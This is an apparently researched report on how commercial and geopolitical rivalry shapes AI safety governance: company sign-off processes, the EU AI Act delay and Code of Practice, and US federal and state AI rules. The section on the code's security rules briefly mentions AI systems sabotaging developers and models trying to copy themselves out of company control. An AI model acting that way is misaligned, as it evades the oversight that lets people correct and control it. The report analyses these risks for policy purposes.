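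His argument is hard to dismiss, because if rivals used the details to accelerate, publishing them would increase the danger that METR was measuring. But it also means that a company can lower its protections because of rivals and then, for the same reason, withhold the information outsiders would need to judge the result. Giving a regulator confidential access would largely solve this problem, since an inspector could review the details without publishing them.

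METR isn't a regulator. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review. It didn't use that right or remove anything, and METR's conclusions were critical enough to suggest that the reviewers weren't holding back. Still, the veto gave Anthropic a power over the review that an airline doesn't have over a safety inspector's report.

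Anthropic's policy has stricter terms for its most powerful models. If a report covers a model that meets the research threshold, and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk, the company must commission a full external review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there, and the company can't stop them from publishing their concerns. As with the competitor commitments, it isn't clear whether the November decision triggers this requirement.

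### Who signs off

At Anthropic, internal experts write the Risk Report and colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it if it relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument.

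The responsible scaling officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it in doubtful cases, and approves decisions under it. Other industries usually divide these jobs. In aviation, a manufacturer's safety manager may approve decisions, but an outside authority writes the rules and has the final say on what they mean.

The trust has gained some power since April 2026. It can demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust about them.

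OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders appointed by the company's leadership, reviews test results and advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Safety staff therefore have a formal role, but the person who can overrule them is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position.

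These structures can lead a company to pause work on a flagship model, even when the threshold involved has no probability attached. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found major progress in coding and hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The newsletter reports that the model had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards during development.

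### Where dissent enters

The value of a sign-off depends on the tests behind it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, after allowing months for earlier ones. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both explanations could be true, but an advisory group can't consider a danger that testers had no time to find. A company that shortens testing can therefore weaken its protections without changing its safety framework.

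Employees are often the only people who can notice problems. At Anthropic, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. But employees now see less than they did. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the complete Risk Report. Now at least 200 people do, and the rest get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. These are ordinary reasons for secrecy, but the change reduces the number of employees who could spot a weak argument.

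Jacob Coxon made his disagreement public on September 8, 2026, when he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about developing AI responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that they are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to mounting concern about runaway AI with an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

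David Robinson, who resigned the following month, had a different complaint. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders rely on, so he is well placed to know how much they leave out. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson worries less about human extinction than about everyday carelessness, and thinks new rules won't help much unless the companies' culture changes.

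### What the disagreement is about

People in these disputes often seem to be arguing only about the size of the danger, and they do differ widely on it. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. Mother Jones calls such a short timeline an outlier even among those who fear AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of a few years. Better evidence could narrow this gap, which is one reason the redactions matter.

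Two people who agree on the odds may still disagree about leaving the race, and measuring the model more carefully can't settle that disagreement. Coxon and Amodei both consider the danger serious enough to justify slowing down, but Amodei believes the outcome would be worse if Anthropic fell behind. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who has criticized the company, cites its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". If that is right, each concession to keep up protects future safety work, but the same concession achieves much less if a company in second place can still do useful research and influence the law.

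The decision also depends on who has the burden of proof, even if everyone accepts the same evidence and the same limit on risk. Suppose the tolerable chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and the evidence fits anything between 0.01% and 2%. If the company has to prove that its model is safe, it must stop, because it can't rule out a 2% chance. The company can carry on if its critics have to prove that the model is dangerous, because they can't rule out a 0.01% chance.

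METR's October review describes a similar situation, in which the best guess is that the risk is low but the evidence is too weak to be confident. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company, which had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. The industry column of the current table still requires such a case. Anthropic's own column mostly requires the company to investigate and report, so development continues by default when there is real doubt. Competitive pressure can have much of its effect through this kind of change, because a company can shift the burden of proof without changing its risk estimates.

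Commercial interest affects all these judgements, and its effect is hard to isolate. Calvin's complaints include Anthropic's computing deals worth $500 billion, its heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. Amodei answered by listing costly choices, such as aggressive filtering of biology questions, delaying a model called Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices cost the company a lot, and notes Amodei's point that a critic could find an ulterior motive for any of them.

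Coxon's case is simpler in this respect. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Colleagues who stayed and held shares had a financial reason to believe the company was safe enough, especially as it prepared to go public. Giving up his shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, though it doesn't show whether he has the odds right.

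## How did the European Union come to delay parts of its AI law?

A company can loosen its own safety framework by publishing a new version, but the European Union needed eight months and the consent of its Parliament and member governments to postpone part of the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The postponed rules cover uses such as sorting job applications. The duties that directly concern catastrophic risk stayed in force, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to fine companies that breach them.

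### Two sets of rules

One part of the Act regulates what people use AI for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict conditions on high-risk uses. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. Companies that sell such systems have to manage the risks, document them and make human oversight possible. People could lose jobs, loans or, in transport and medicine, their lives if these systems fail, but few failures would be catastrophic in scale.

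The other part regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, regardless of how people use them. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of the most capable models, which the law classes as having "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

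Only the duties for this class concern catastrophic risk directly. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to those duties, requires every participating company to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

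### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

In September 2024, a few weeks after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology, partly because of heavy, overlapping regulation. A year later, he called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

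The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on November 19, 2025, as part of a larger package, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An omnibus is a single bill that amends several laws. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the package should cut administrative work and make the EU "more competitive in the technology sector". *European AI FOMO* (Bieker and Nolan, 2026) blames much of the Commission's change of course on a fear of missing out on AI.

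The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start after it had confirmed that standards and other aids were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, preferred to make those the fixed start dates.

A harder dispute concerned products that already have their own safety laws. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that many industry groups argued that makers of medical devices, machinery or toys should not have to follow a second set of rules under the AI Act. Michael McNamara, the Irish member who led the negotiations for Parliament, accepted that companies struggle with overlapping rules but warned that moving AI into product laws could delay standards and end up as deregulation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called the idea "very dangerous"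 because those laws contain no safeguards specific to AI. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of a doll whose chatbot tells a child to do something harmful.

Negotiators expected to agree in late April 2026, but the talks failed over this list of products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. On May 7 they reached a deal that moved only machinery out of the Act's general high-risk framework. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law by August 2028. For other products, it may limit individual requirements of the Act where the product's own law already gives equivalent protection.

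Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. It entered into force as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on July 27, six days before the first high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
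| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

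### Late standards or fear of falling behind?

In the regulation's opening paragraphs, the European Union gives administrative reasons for the delay. The technical standards that offer companies a ready-made way to comply were late, and so were the arrangements for checking systems before sale and the national authorities that enforce the rules. The EU says that keeping the old date would have risked a large rise in costs. It also says that its changes don't reduce the level of protection the Act seeks. That last claim is hard to accept for the period of the delay, because people who apply for jobs in early 2027 will lack safeguards they would have had under the original timetable.

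The practical problems were real. Member governments had not finished setting up the national enforcement bodies, and the law can't work without them. Standards were a lesser problem because, as Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, they are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways.

The fixed dates only partly match the official reasons for the delay. The first high-risk rules will start to apply in December 2027, regardless of when standards and authorities are ready. But fixed dates give companies legal certainty, and Legal 500 advises them not to plan on a further extension.

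The EU mentions competitiveness only once in these opening paragraphs, to explain why it wants standards that serve both the AI Act and existing product laws. None of its official reasons for the delay refers to a rival. The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but a European company can still lose more from strict rules if Europe is its main market and its rivals can grow elsewhere first.

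Some of the changes make more sense as an effort to cut companies' costs than as a response to late standards. Under the Act, a provider can decide that a system used in a high-risk area isn't really high-risk, but it must register that decision in a public database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration, as AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* recounts. The final law keeps it but requires less information. It also softens the duty to teach staff about AI. These changes are permanent and don't depend on when the standards are ready.

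Campaigners see industry pressure behind the delays. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, calculated that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with nongovernmental organizations, according to Soares. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory described a consultation on AI policy with 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. The two groups also report that organizers of one event asked attendees which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry".

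The figures show who had access to the Commission, but not whose arguments changed the law. Access could have mattered through the Commission's workshops. According to an analysis on Jean Monnet Saar, a European law site, the Commission identified stakeholders' complaints in these workshops and based specific amendments on them, while politicians argued more generally that Europe needed less regulation.

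AlgorithmWatch and other campaign groups object that the Commission reopened the Act without a proper impact assessment. They warn that the EU's retreat could reinforce a race to the bottom among governments. They also fear that powerful companies will treat the years between a law's adoption and its application as a second chance to weaken it. Companies could do the same with rules on catastrophic risk, which often need years of preparation too.

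### Systems that may never have to comply

The delay widened a gap in the original Act. A high-risk system put on the market before the rules apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Caroli told Soares that a hiring system launched before December 2, 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Under the original timetable, the cutoff would have been August 2026.

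Under the exemption, a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterward, as long as the design stays the same. It could sell one copy in November 2027 and thousands in 2028. Lagodinsky calls this a "loophole" and thinks it encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early, because those have the most obligations to avoid.

The exemption for systems launched early has limits. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Software also changes quickly, and Legal 500 reminds companies tempted by an early launch that a significant redesign will bring the system under the Act. The effect of this rule depends on how strictly regulators interpret "significant". A company that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to avoid redesigning its system, even if the redesign would make it safer.

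General-purpose models have no permanent exemption of this kind. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The case that the Act asks too much

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticizes the delay from the opposite direction in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus moved its deadlines without fixing its design. European standards bodies are writing standards for sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education, and a standard that works for hospitals may be almost useless for schools. Few organizations are qualified to carry out the required checks. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it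 at the new deadline.

Raposo also thinks uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to cope with rules that a start-up can't manage. Badly designed rules can therefore hurt smaller European competitors without protecting anyone. Raposo praises the new ban on AI-generated intimate images as a precise answer to a demonstrable problem, and wishes the rest of the omnibus had followed that example. The Good Lobby (2026) similarly suggests that the omnibus may have made the rules even more complicated.

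Raposo does worry that regulation could leave Europe without an AI industry. But most of these complaints would be valid even if Europe had no rivals, because a rule that companies can't apply consistently protects people poorly. They are stronger reasons to rewrite the requirements than to delay them, although rewriting would take longer than changing a date.

### What the delay left alone

The omnibus leaves unchanged the articles that define models with systemic risk, set out their providers' duties and let the Commission fine those providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

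The law became stronger in one respect. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises many of the AI systems that companies build on their own models. For those systems, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine records, question staff and impose recurring penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

The duties on the most advanced models may have survived partly because they affect so few companies. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet them, and gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples, according to a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A European manufacturer worried about rules for AI in its machines has little to gain from freeing American developers from these duties. That the duties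 survived is therefore only modest evidence that rules on catastrophic risk can withstand competitive pressure.

The omnibus did remove the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act, a binding EU measure that would have made the code more authoritative. The European Union argues that formal approval isn't necessary, because such codes have limited legal effect anyway.

### Did competition shape the Code of Practice?

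The Act doesn't specify how much testing or security is enough, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to help show that they meet their duties. The Commission notes that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

Under this chapter, a company must define measurable levels of risk, explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Unlike an aviation regulator, the code doesn't set a sufficient level of safety, because the company writes the criteria itself. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, nevertheless called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to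 test and secure their models.

AI companies influenced the text. The drafters describe several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and mention "difficult trade-offs" without saying what they gave up. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, they wrote that they had focused on simplifying and clarifying the code. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that AI stakeholders had co-designed the final version and that it was "aligned with their needs".

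None of these statements shows that fear of falling behind weakened a safeguard. Simplifying a document can reduce paperwork without reducing protection, and the drafters also had to respect legal constraints.

The drafters openly wanted to limit how many companies the duties covered. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They argued that the Act targets the most advanced models, so the Commission should update the threshold or apply the duties only to risks specific to those models.

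Such a change would make the law's coverage depend more on how a model compares with its rivals. Under the Act, the capabilities that count are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model could drop out of the strict class because others had overtaken it, even though it was just as dangerous as before. The computing threshold gives some protection, since the amount of computation used to make a model stays the same when a competitor releases a larger one.

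### When a rival's model counts

The code has no general competitor clause. A company must decide whether the risks from its own model are acceptable, and the code doesn't list a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to accept more risk. But because the company chooses its criteria, the code doesn't clearly rule out an argument from marginal risk. A company that made this argument would have to justify it to the AI Office.

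Developments at rival companies can make the code's demands stricter. A company may have to reassess its model after a serious incident involving a similar one, including a competitor's. The code also requires each company's safety framework to be "state-of-the-art", so the standard for an adequate framework should rise as safety methods improve elsewhere.

A company can also reduce its workload by comparing its model with a "safe reference model". It must know the reference model in detail, show that its own model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and have no reason to expect materially greater risk. The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, but a model released before the code's publication is exempt if there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. If the comparison succeeds, the company doesn't need outside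 evaluators and can skip some reporting, but it still needs appropriate safeguards.

This is closer to the French rule for trams than to OpenAI's clause, because the company has to compare its model with something safe. It will rarely know enough about a rival's closed model to use it as the reference, so it will mostly use its own earlier models. A company could try to justify much more dangerous models through a series of small increases in risk, but each new reference model would first have to pass its own full assessment.

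The code's security rules come much closer to a competitor clause. They don't apply to any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. One developer's release can therefore end another's duty to secure its model, even if both models are dangerous. The rules still cover closed models that are ahead of every open one, but older closed models become exempt as open models catch up.

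The exemption makes some sense for theft, but the security rules also cover sabotage by employees or AI systems, and models that try to copy themselves out of the company's control. A rival's open model doesn't reduce those dangers. An exempt company would still have to keep the risk of losing control acceptable under the rest of the code, but it would not have to use the specific protections that Samwald and colleagues list, such as isolating models from other systems and checking training data for tampering.

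## How has rivalry with China shaped American rules on AI safety?

On May 21, 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on government testing of frontier models hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to AP's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). The testing would have been voluntary, so any company that thought it too slow could have declined. None of the European Union's official reasons for its own delay refers to a rival.

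American companies had been making the same argument since at least 2018, at first mostly against rules unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### From sales pitch to national policy

American fear of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used that fear. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One of the officials came to see this as a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

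The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes how the argument about competing with China has also been used against antitrust and privacy bills. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper warning that antitrust bills in Congress would endanger national security, partly because some of the restrictions would apply to American companies but not foreign ones. Twelve former defense and intelligence officials then signed a letter making a similar argument. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The next year, an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in arguing against a federal privacy bill.

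These claims were factually weak because China was tightening its own antitrust enforcement and data protection law at the time. They also didn't persuade everyone in government. In a July 2021 order, President Joe Biden wrote that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

The argument reached general AI regulation with the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, industry witnesses first linked light regulation to American values and rivalry between nations, and several senators then did the same. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have restricted the release of dangerous models. A slogan on the website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".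 Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but the slogan is poor evidence of his reasons.

Fear of China also led the United States to adopt a stricter rule. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly because some officials and researchers believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain lasting dominance. A government can try to stay ahead by slowing its rival or by freeing its own companies from rules, and the Biden administration mostly chose to slow China.

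Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, a new order that month made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July 2025, CIO Dive reported, Trump promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI.

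Senior officials usually describe the danger of falling behind as defeat rather than lost sales. When Vice President Vance warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, he described how bad losing would be, but not how likely a pause was to cause it. Defense Secretary Hegseth put the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", but he was writing about military AI, where a slower country might lose a war. His comparison doesn't automatically apply to a rule that requires a company to test a chatbot before releasing it.

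Transformer's history documents well who made the argument and when, but is less conclusive on whether it changed any official's mind. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic, although the article also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a leading promoter of the race. Some advocates clearly had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

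### The campaign to override state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

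Nearly every senator refused to suspend state AI laws for a decade, even though senators still worried about China. At a hearing two months earlier, as Abiri notes, the Republican Ted Cruz had said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell had said that she wanted to win too.

The administration then tried to do much the same without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, Trump directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic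 Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Colorado changed its law before any court had ruled on the challenge to it. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on consumer notices, which a privacy group said removed many safety and testing requirements. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, and the law addressed unfair decisions, not catastrophic risks. But a state facing years of litigation has a reason to accept a weaker law, even if it might have won.

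Utah's HB 286 was much closer to a rule on catastrophic risk. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and former Google employee. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, but on February 12 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to bring the bill back.

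Cost explains much of this campaign, even apart from rivalry with China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group behind the 2021 antitrust paper, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example at a December panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), saying that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do so. Companies would object to such conflicts even without Chinese competition.

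Much of the resistance to freezing state AI laws is about federalism. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a House draft that would have frozen these laws for three years. Fiefia, one of the signers, accepts that Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep authority over issues such as fraud and children's safety. He told the panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". A speaker at Brookings called the AI race with China partly an after-the-fact rationalization of American policy. That description fits the fight over state laws fairly well, because the burden of following 50 different sets of rules sounds more urgent when a foreign rival doesn't share it.

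### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois passed AI safety laws anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose risk analyses, report safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also share some internal assessments with the state in confidence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires a published framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, also due to take effect at the start of 2027, is similar but requires yearly independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to require them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar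 on Frontier AI* (2026).

The protection these laws guarantee depends on how far a company may weaken the safety framework it has to follow. In California, a company can weaken its framework as much as it likes, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification. The law doesn't limit which justifications count, so a company could cite a rival's release.

The framework that a state can enforce may also promise less than the company's other commitments, since OpenAI and Anthropic both keep a separate document for legal compliance. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and the law gave California no way to stop the change.

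New York's original ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models would have applied regardless of a company's own policy, but the amended act dropped it. Illinois's audits could make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it follows its framework. But they would keep the standard from falling only if auditors could also reject a framework for being too weak.

The reasons on record for weakening these bills as they passed are mostly domestic. In California they included a shortage of auditors and the expense for smaller companies. New York's changes brought its law closer to California's, which makes it easier for companies to comply with both. The warnings about China in 2024 may have made legislators more cautious about what to propose next. Yet Illinois enacted the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped, seven months after Trump ordered his lawyers to challenge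 state laws.

### Trump's postponed order

The order that Trump refused to sign in May was modest. Most of it was about protecting government computers from AI-assisted hacking. The part on frontier models would have let developers give the government access to a model up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, so that officials could find and fix weaknesses. The National Security Agency would have decided which models were powerful enough to qualify. The drafters also wrote that nothing in this part authorized mandatory licensing, as the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein explain in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

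Sacks, who had left the White House, phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on a worry within the industry that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system in practice, which would slow American companies and let China take the lead. Musk and Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

Each step in that argument is possible. Voluntary programs sometimes become compulsory, and Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, concede that companies that take part will release their models later than those that don't. But the argument includes the burden of a licensing system, which the order's text explicitly ruled out. Trump may also have had simpler reasons, since one source said he "just hates regulation".

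Trump signed a revised version on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* still rules out compulsory licensing, but within twelve days the maximum period of early access for voluntary review had been cut from 90 days to 30. Some dangers, including help with biological weapons, take months to test for. However, the order was mainly about hacking, and a month may be enough to patch the worst security holes.

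Senator Bernie Sanders said the signed order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it still gave officials too much room to extend their control.

The administration didn't always leave decisions to the companies. Anthropic suspended access to its two most advanced models because of restrictions under American export controls. The suspension lasted from June 12, ten days after the signing, until July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Washington could thus keep a leading American model off the market for nearly three weeks, despite its fear of losing the lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had warned that without an agreed review process, the government would deal with companies in an "opaque and essentially lawless" way.

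### The calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. The industry had told politicians for years that safety rules would make America lose its lead, but several of its most powerful executives now wanted government help to slow down. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

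Trump gave the industry's old answer, telling reporters in Ireland the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said the country could add guardrails, but that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports that in a later post, he warned that guardrails could undermine America's lead and alleged a "sick conspiracy" against AI that would benefit China most. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vance was more measured this time, saying that Americans shouldn't be afraid of AI but acknowledging that it carries risks.

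Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted companies to take the lead on safety and proposed a meeting with their executives to agree on safeguards. He objected partly to haste, which would be a reason to write rules carefully even without a rival. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, urged immediate action. His colleague Ro Khanna wanted a full pause on AI that improves itself, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

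Sacks opposed new rules but not a slowdown. If the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also accused them of wanting protection from lawsuits. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, quotes him calling Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals.

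The position of Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is harder to classify. In May, while American and Chinese officials were discussing AI guardrails, he said that China would not be talking if it were ahead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. On this view, a lead helps safety because it gives America bargaining power. He belonged to the faction that reportedly wanted Trump to sign the May order. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

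By September, Bessent was talking mostly about liability. He told a House committee that AI companies were asking for an exemption from it and that Congress should refuse, because the best safeguard was to hold them responsible for what they build (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Amodei's essay had in fact asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss certain safety matters, and critics understood this as a waiver from antitrust law. OpenAI, however, had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. In a television interview reported in Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026), Bessent said of the companies, "They can slow down any time they want to."

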